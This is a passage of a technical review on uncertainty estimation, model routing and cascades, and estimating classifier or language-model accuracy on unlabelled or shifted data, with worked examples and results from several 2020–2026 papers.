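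They had predicted this collapse before running the method on GSM8K. On the arithmetic data, they estimated each stored problem's difficulty from its neighbours' difficulty, and the estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the true values. Problems with similar text were nearly always equally hard, so the retrieval system was in effect looking up difficulty. The number of steps in a GSM8K problem depends on its solution rather than its wording, so they expected the method to fail there. The same check on GSM8K later gave a correlation of only 0.23. They have tested only two datasets, once each, but the check requires no new model calls.

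Retrieval predicted small-model errors on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.607, compared with 0.872 for entropy on the same problems. When it escalates 56% of questions, it uses about 6.8 units per question. Escalating the same share at random uses 6.7, so nearly all of the saving comes from using the large model less often. Grading the 150 stored problems took another 3,300 units, which the saving offsets after about 635 questions. Unlike entropy, retrieval also needs a gold label for every stored question.

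The sampling can also be moved offline. Moslem and Kelleher describe a router whose developers computed semantic entropy for a weak and a strong model on training questions, then trained a classifier to predict from the question alone which model would do better by that measure. This needs no gold labels, but a model that repeats the same wrong answer counts as reliable in the training data.

### Entropy across different models

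Two models that each repeat an error may repeat different ones. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, test this on programming problems. Their method, ensemble semantic entropy, averages the group probabilities over L models and takes the entropy of the result:

p̄(c) = (1/L) Σ_ℓ p_ℓ(c)

H_ens = −Σ_c p̄(c) ln p̄(c)

The ensemble's semantic entropy equals the models' average semantic entropy plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much their distributions differ. If all of one model's programs fall into one group and all of another model's fall into a second group, each model's own entropy is zero, but the ensemble entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If both models make the same error every time, the ensemble entropy is still zero.

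Wei and colleagues group programs by running them on test inputs that a language model wrote and checking whether the outputs match, so they don't need to know the correct outputs. In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B wrote three different programs with the same mistake, so its entropy was zero. Programs from GLM4-9B contained a different mistake, which raised the ensemble entropy.

To measure how common such repetition is, they generated six programs for each of a set of easy problems and kept the problems where at least three programs were wrong. At least five of the six programs shared the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems when GLM4-9B wrote all six, and on 49% when Qwen3-8B did. The share fell to 6% when each model wrote three. Any five of these programs include some from both models, so the result shows that the two models rarely make the same error.

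On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, pairing gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B gave a correlation of −0.712 between entropy and the average share of hidden tests passed, stronger than either model's own (−0.596 and −0.668). Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B also strengthened the correlation, from −0.674 to −0.740, but this is weaker evidence that combining models helps, because GLM4-9B alone reached −0.737 on its own programs.

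The gains were larger when the system had to accept very few wrong programs. When it could accept at most 5% of the wrong programs, a threshold on Qwen3-Coder-30B's own entropy accepted 18% of the correct ones, and a threshold on ensemble entropy accepted 49%. Part of this gain may come from better programs, since the ensemble chose from both models' output. Doubling the limit to 10% also doubled the single-model share, to 36%. This pattern is typical when many programs tie at the lowest score, here zero, because no threshold can separate them.

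Wei and colleagues then built a cascade that starts with two smaller models and escalates to Qwen3-Coder-485B. It solved 86.1% of the problems, compared with 87.7% for the best method that used only the large model, and needed 65% less computation. With one small model in the first stage instead of two, it solved 81.8%. But the cascade also used the example tests that come with each problem, which are a partial answer key. When it used only ensemble entropy to decide whether to escalate, 74% of the programs it accepted at the first stage were correct, compared with 92% when it also used the tests.

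Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than disagreement is of an error. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) attributes this to shared training data, which can lead several models to the same error. Its researchers found their first previously undetected faulty code translation when a second model disagreed with the original one.

Gorbett and Jana use a second model more cheaply. It reads the first model's answer without generating one of its own, and the score measures how improbable it finds the answer's T tokens:

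cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t ln p_v(y_t | x, y_<t))

Here p_v is the second model's probability for each token, given the question x and the earlier tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own token entropy. When Qwen2.5-7B scored OLMo-3-7B's answers, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.90. The method saves little compute on multiple-choice questions, because reading a one-letter answer takes the second model about as much compute as generating one. On trivia questions with a supporting passage, Llama-3-8B's own perplexity detected wrong answers better (AUROC 0.885) than Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on the same answers (0.772).

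*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes another method, Semantic Energy, which needs no second model. It replaces the groups' probabilities with a score based on the model's raw token scores. Ten identical wrong answers no longer automatically score zero, but the method can distinguish them from ten correct answers only if the raw token scores differ.

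### Routing by weak–strong disagreement

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, estimate how much escalation would improve an answer, still without correctness labels. Let q(y) be the chance that answer y is correct and s(y) the chance that the strong model gives it. If the weak model has answered y_w, the gain from escalating is the strong model's chance of being right minus the weak answer's:

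gain = Σ_y q(y)s(y) − q(y_w)

Nobody knows q without labels, so they substitute the strong model's own distribution s:

score = Σ_y s(y)² − s(y_w) = [1 − s(y_w)] − [1 − Σ_y s(y)²]

The first bracket is the chance that an answer from the strong model disagrees with the weak model's answer. The second is the chance that two of the strong model's answers disagree with each other. The table shows four invented cases.

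| Strong model's answers | Weak answer | Weak–strong disagreement | Strong self-disagreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| always A | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A 80%, B 20% | B | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| ten answers, 10% each | an eleventh | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The question in the last row is probably too hard for both models, so the score correctly favours not escalating it. In the second row, the weak model might answer B every time. Its semantic entropy would then be zero, but the score would still be 1, the maximum. Escalating corrects a confident error if A is right, but replaces a right answer with a wrong one if B is right. The method therefore depends on the strong model usually being correct.

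Measuring disagreement directly would require calling the strong model on every question. Noorani and colleagues instead sample both models' answers to training questions, calculate how often they disagree, and train probes on the weak model's activations to predict the two brackets. Routing a new question then takes only one answer from the weak model, and the cost condition becomes γ > 1/(1 − r). If 56% of questions are escalated (r = 0.56), the strong model has to cost only about 2.3 times as much as the weak one to meet this condition.

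The next table gives accuracy when the system escalates 20% of questions. We drew eight samples from the weak model because semantic entropy needs several to be competitive. Spider questions require database queries, and AceCode questions require short programs. The supervised probe was trained on gold labels to predict whether the weak model's answer is right.

| Dataset | No escalation | Disagreement score | Semantic entropy | Supervised probe | Best possible |
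|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 54.3% | 66.2% |
| Spider | 54.4% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 74.2% |
| AceCode | 44.9% | 52.0% | 49.3% | 50.3% | 64.8% |

The label-free disagreement score beat the supervised probe on all three datasets, but the probe estimates the small model's error, while the score estimates the gain from escalation. A fairer comparison would train a probe on labels to predict that gain. Subtracting the strong model's self-disagreement added 2.8 points on MATH-500 but almost nothing on the other two datasets. Semantic entropy did relatively well on MATH-500, where final answers are easy to group, and slightly outperformed the disagreement score when the system escalated half the questions.

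These results come from ranking all the test questions and escalating the top fifth, so a deployed system would need a threshold chosen from earlier questions. Those questions don't need gold labels if the aim is only to keep escalation within a set limit.

Disagreement is also easier to define than correctness in multi-step tasks, such as shopping on a website. Two actions agree if they make the same tool call or change the environment in the same way, so nobody has to judge whether the step was a good one. In both multi-step environments that Noorani and colleagues tested, disagreement was a better routing signal than the best label-free alternative. Subtracting self-disagreement helped on the shopping task, where the strong model was very capable, but not on a tool-use benchmark where it struggled.

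### Uncertainty within one reasoning trace

Sampling several answers can be unnecessary if a single solution shows enough signs that it may be wrong. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty at every token of a model's written reasoning. They use the entropy of the next-token distribution, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, and the size of p's gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The gradient estimates how much p would change if the model had learned slightly different parameters.

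The method computes each measure for the next token and again for the final answer, which gives six curves per solution. Five numbers summarise each curve: its average near the start, in the middle and near the end, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A logistic regression on these 30 numbers predicts whether the final answer is right. The method needs graded answers to train the regression but not to make predictions, whereas semantic entropy needs labels only to set a threshold or check its error rate.

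On GSM8K, the AUROC from a single solution ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Pishehvar and colleagues, using a different model, got 0.791 from three sampled answers and 0.865 from five. One solution may therefore be about as informative as three samples while requiring a third as much generation. However, the gradients and final-answer curves in the full set of features require extra computation at every token. A single measure, such as next-token entropy, still gave an AUROC of up to 0.78.

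Grünefeld and colleagues also reached 0.801 from the first 300 tokens alone, which could let a system stop a bad attempt early. But GSM8K solutions are often short, so 300 tokens may be most of the solution for some models. The method was less reliable on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, where the regression reached 0.799 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.519 to 0.672 for the other four models.

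Wrong solutions usually had higher token entropy, and it fell less as the solution went on. But gradient uncertainty for the final answer was lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this as a sign that wrong answers are closer to the model's training data. A rule that trusted answers with low gradient uncertainty would therefore tend to prefer wrong ones. The regression avoids this only because its training data include the correct labels.

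## Estimating accuracy on a whole unlabelled test set

A hospital that can't tell which of its classifier's answers are wrong may still want to know how many are wrong. Averaging a score over many inputs cancels most of its random errors, but not errors that are all in the same direction. Those errors can't be detected from unlabelled data.

Suppose the classifier answers 1,000 new scans. Doctors' later diagnoses might match all 1,000 answers or contradict all of them. The scans, the classifier and its outputs are the same in both cases, so any accuracy estimate computed from them is the same too. An estimate of 50% is off by 50 points in both cases, and any other estimate is off by more in one of them.

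Labelled data from the past are not enough to estimate accuracy on new inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even perfect knowledge of past inputs and labels, and of how new inputs are distributed, does not determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier. This also requires an assumption about what changed that leaves only one possible distribution of labels for each new input. If two remain possible, a classifier could always choose, on inputs where the two differ, a class that is less likely under the first than under the second. It would make more errors under the first, even though the available data would be the same.

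The assumption can change the estimate a lot. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia, and that 90% of pneumonia scans and 10% of healthy scans look cloudy. A classifier that answers "pneumonia" only for cloudy scans is right 90% of the time. At a second hospital, half of all scans are cloudy.

| Assumption | What stays the same | Share with pneumonia at the second hospital | Accuracy there |
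|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the chance of pneumonia, given how the scan looks | 26% | 74% |
| Label shift | how scans look, given the diagnosis | 50% | 90% |

Both rows fit everything the engineers can observe. If the classifier's probabilities were calibrated at the first hospital, its average confidence at the second is 74%, so an engineer who reports that number as the accuracy is assuming covariate shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few features to change together, and proves that engineers can identify such a change under its assumptions.

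### Labels that the builder has already seen

Restricting the rules that could have produced the labels also narrows down the possible labellings. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies how many labels an evaluator needs under such a restriction if the model's builder may have trained on the test set. This is a common worry with language models, whose training data cover much of the internet.

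In Talwar's setting, an unknown rule c from a known class C determines the labels. The evaluator and the builder receive the same sample S of n labelled examples. The builder then produces any model f, and the evaluator sees its answers on S and estimates its error rate, err(f). The error rate is evaluable if some procedure gives estimates Ê that satisfy two conditions for every rule and every input distribution under consideration:

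E_S[ sup_f (Ê − err(f)) ] ≤ e(n)

E_S[ inf_f (Ê − err(f)) ] ≥ −e(n)

The term e(n) must shrink to zero as n grows. E_S averages over possible samples, while sup and inf pick out the models whose error rates the procedure overestimates and underestimates most. The procedure therefore has to work even if a builder has seen the sample and chosen the model to mislead the evaluator.

Such a builder can memorise the sample and give arbitrary answers on other inputs. Talwar proves that evaluation in this setting is possible essentially only when a limited number of inputs account for nearly all cases. Some real data come close to meeting this condition. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 1,000 distinct words made up nearly three quarters of the total.

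Talwar then gives the evaluator fresh unlabelled inputs and lets them query the model on those inputs. In general, the evaluator still needs at least as many labelled points as the VC dimension of the class C, however many unlabelled points they have.

VC dimension measures how flexible a class of rules is. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For rules of the form "positive above some threshold", it is 1, because they can give a single point either label but can't make the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative.

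Parity rules on three bits have a VC dimension of 3. Each rule picks some of the three positions and outputs 1 if they contain an odd number of 1s, which gives eight rules. A rule labels 100 as 1 only if it uses the first position, and the same holds for 010 with the second position and 001 with the third. Each of the eight ways to label these three points therefore matches exactly one rule. Four points have 16 possible labellings, so eight rules can't produce them all.

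The same rules show how the proof works. Suppose the evaluator and the builder both know that 100 has label 1 and 010 has label 0. Two rules fit, one using only the first bit and one using the first and third. They differ whenever the third bit is 1, which is half of all inputs. Suppose the true rule is chosen at random from these two, and the builder also picks one of them at random as the model. If the picks match, the error rate is 0, and otherwise it is 50%. The evaluator can query the model on all eight inputs, but the model's answers don't depend on which rule is true. The safest estimate is 25%, which is always 25 points off. One more label, for 001, would show which rule is true.

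This is the two-case argument again, limited to labellings that some rule in the class could produce. By the formal theorem, if the labelled sample leaves the true rule undetermined with constant probability, the evaluator's error can't converge to zero as the number of unlabelled inputs grows. The step from this result to the VC dimension holds only "generically", in Talwar's word, so there are exceptions. The remaining error may also be tiny if the rules that still fit the labelled sample differ on very few inputs.

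With fresh labels, which the model's builder has not seen, an evaluator needs a number proportional to 1/α² to estimate accuracy to within α, whatever the VC dimension. About 400 fresh random labels give a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, even for a large network. The bound applies to labels the builder has already seen, and its VC dimension is that of the class of possible true rules, not of the model.

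Given enough shared labels, unlabelled inputs can become useful. It isn't enough to check that the model fits the labels and resembles some rule in the class, because the builder could memorise the labelled points and follow a different rule everywhere else. Talwar instead uses a self-corrector, a procedure that queries the model at random points to work out the rule g closest to it. For parities, it relies on the identity

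c(x) = c(x ⊕ r) ⊕ c(r)

where ⊕ adds bits without carrying and r is a random input. If f follows a parity rule except for occasional mistakes, combining its answers at x ⊕ r and r usually gives that rule's answer at x. The evaluator compares g with the labelled sample, and f with g on fresh unlabelled inputs. If g fits all of a large enough sample and f differs from g on 3% of fresh inputs, f's error rate is about 3%. Talwar proves similar results for a few other simple classes, but chest X-rays have no known identity of this kind.

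### Estimators that assume what has changed

Practical estimators rely on patterns in past data instead. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) estimated accuracy from the distance between the test and training image distributions, on the assumption that a larger distance means more errors.

Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy using a confidence threshold. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 labelled past images right, they set the threshold so that 100 of those images, the same as the number of errors, score below it. If 180 of 1,000 new images then score below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 82%. On the past data, the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right answers below it. The method assumes that these two numbers stay equal on new data, and any difference between them is the number of images by which the estimate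 is off. An increase in confident errors alone would therefore make the estimate too high.

The table gives the average error of three estimators in percentage points. All three use probabilities recalibrated on past data. In the last four rows, each class groups several ImageNet categories, and "new kinds" means that the test images show categories missing from training.

| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement between two networks | Confidence threshold |
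|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected or redrawn images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold was the best of the three on every row, but an error of 18 points is too large for most deployment decisions.

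Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, measure how strongly the new data would change the classifier if it trained on them. They give each image a stand-in label, which is the classifier's own answer if its probability is above 0.5 and a random class otherwise. They then compute the gradient of the loss for the network's last layer. For the weights of class k, an image with features x, predicted probability p_k and stand-in label ỹ contributes

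(p_k − ỹ_k) x

where ỹ_k is 1 if k is the stand-in label and 0 otherwise. A confident answer contributes almost nothing, while an uncertain one with a random label contributes a lot. The size of the average gradient is the score, and larger values should mean lower accuracy.

The method assumes that the classifier's mistakes fall mostly on inputs where its confidence is low. An image whose predicted class has a probability of 0.95 adds equally little to the gradient whether the prediction is right or wrong. With only two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the random labels are almost never used.

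On corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, the score explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy. On Office-31, which has photographs of office objects from three sources, it explained about 61%, based on only six pairs of training and test sources. Converting the score into an accuracy estimate requires labelled datasets with changes similar to those in the test set, because a line fitted to blurred images may not predict accuracy on images from a new camera.

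In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) estimated a language model's accuracy on a new task using labelled data from other tasks. They studied in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples of the task. They summarised the model's confidence scores on each dataset as a profile of 20 or 100 evenly spaced percentiles, then trained a small second model, or "meta-model", on other labelled datasets to predict accuracy from this profile. The method assumes that a given profile corresponds to the same accuracy on a new task as on the old ones.

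The meta-model beat all the simpler estimators in 8 of 12 combinations of language model and task collection. On average it was as accurate as marking 40 answers per task, though this varied widely. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, its error was about 2.5 points for OPT-13B, as good as marking 128 answers, but 11 points for LLaMA-13B, no better than marking about eight. On MMLU, both OPT models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and predicting their average accuracy on other subjects did slightly better than the meta-model. Estimates from Garg and colleagues' threshold were off by 20 to 38 points in these tests, so a threshold that transfers between image sets may not transfer between language tasks.

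### A meta-learned evaluator for new models

Fu and colleagues trained a separate meta-model for each language model. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) aims to estimate the accuracy of a new model on new data. Its system, MetaEvaluator, works in four steps.

1. They run a pool of reference models on many labelled datasets. For each pair, they record the model's accuracy and a shift descriptor, made up of three distances between the model's internal representations of its training data and of the dataset.
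2. They train a small network g to predict accuracy from the descriptor and a context vector, a list of 512 numbers specific to each model. Training alternates between adjusting the context vectors and adjusting g.
3. For a new model, they keep g fixed and fit only a new context vector, using the new model's results on labelled reference datasets.
4. They compute the descriptor for the unlabelled target data, and g predicts the accuracy.

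Step 3 needs labelled data for the same kind of task, so only the target data are unlabelled. For closed models that return only text, a separate encoder turns the outputs into representations.

The mean error was 3.7 points for models that turn questions into database queries, compared with 9.6 for the best alternative, and 3.8 points for image classifiers, compared with 9.7. For five models tested using only their text output, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, it was 4.7 points, compared with 10.9. Setup took about three hours, and each new model then took one to two minutes.

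MetaEvaluator assumes that accuracy depends on the descriptor in the same way for the target data as for the reference data. Pham and colleagues made their reference images by changing things such as lighting and background while keeping the class the same. The evaluator therefore had no examples of images that look the same but now have a different correct label, and the descriptor would not reflect such a change. A relation learned on one population can even reverse on another, as it did for the difficulty probe in the AIMO challenge. The estimates are also less accurate when the model architectures are unfamiliar. The mean error rose from 3.1 points when the reference pool covered at least three quarters of the test architectures to 7.5 when it covered less than a quarter.

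Pham and colleagues list prediction intervals (ranges that contain the true accuracy with a stated probability) among their aims, but they don't report how often such intervals are correct. The margins in their results apply to the average error, so 3.7 ± 0.8 points means that the average error is probably between 2.9 and 4.5. Single estimates can be much further off. An engineer could build an interval by holding out some reference models and datasets, estimating accuracy on them, and finding the error that 90% of those estimates stay below. The interval would be reliable only if the new model and data resembled the ones held out.

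### Correcting the estimate with a few labels

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, avoid assumptions about how the data have changed by buying some labels from the new data. They also run a second model, the proxy, which gives every item in the test pool a cheap label that may be wrong. Let ℓ be the classifier's loss measured with a true label and ℓ̃ its loss measured with the proxy's label. If the items to label are a simple random sample, the estimate of the average loss is

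R̂ = mean of ℓ on the sample − λ (mean of ℓ̃ on the sample − mean of ℓ̃ on the whole pool)

The bracket shows whether the sample happens to contain too many items on which the classifier and the proxy disagree. It averages zero over random samples, so subtracting it adds no bias for any fixed λ, however bad the proxy is.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 unlabelled scans and pays doctors to label 100 of them. The classifier is wrong on 24 of the 100. It disagrees with the proxy on 18 of the 100 but on only 14% of the whole pool, so the sample seems harder than the pool. With λ = 1, the estimated error rate is 24 − (18 − 14) = 20%. This equals 14 + (24 − 18), which is the proxy's estimate of 14% plus the 6 points by which the proxy underestimated the error rate on the labelled sample.

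The gain in precision depends on how strongly disagreement with the proxy correlates with the classifier's errors. Suppose that across the pool the classifier is wrong on 20% of scans, disagrees with the proxy on 14%, and both on 12%. The table gives the standard error (the typical distance between estimate and truth) from labelling 100 randomly chosen scans. In the last column, disagreement is just as common but unrelated to the classifier's errors.

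| λ | Estimate from this sample | Standard error, useful proxy | Standard error, useless proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labels only) | 24.0% | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.5 | 22.0% | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 0.76 | 20.9% | 3.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 20.0% | 3.1 points | 5.3 points |

With the best λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the variance from labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two losses. Here ρ is 0.66 and the best λ is 0.76, so 100 labels with the proxy are as informative as about 178 without it. A useless proxy makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

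The method also chooses which items to label, and this is where an estimate of difficulty helps. The ideal is to pick item i with probability proportional to

|ℓ_i − λ(ℓ̃_i − R̃)|

where R̃ is the average proxy loss over the pool. Because ℓ_i is unknown before purchase, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use a further model to predict it. Picking likely errors more often would inflate the estimate, so they give each chosen item a weight that corrects for its chance of selection. Early in a large pool, an item with half the average chance counts about twice. Every item keeps at least a small chance, so confident errors can still enter the sample.

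They tested the method with 500 labels on four regression datasets and two image datasets, repeating each test 1,000 times. It generally had a lower median squared error than random sampling and two earlier active methods. With very few labels, the earlier method that fills in missing losses with a model's predictions sometimes did better, despite its bias. On Tiny-ImageNet, the new method with λ = 1 only matched random sampling. The other earlier method did worse than random sampling on both image datasets, probably because it predicted poorly which items had high losses.

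The method also gives confidence intervals. The theory behind them assumes a large number of labels, but in the experiments the 90% intervals reached their stated coverage with no more labels than the alternatives needed, and they were narrower.

These guarantees apply to one fixed model and one pool of data. If the hospital trains the classifier on the purchased labels, it can't use them in the same way to test the new version. If its patient population changes, it has to buy labels for some of the new scans.
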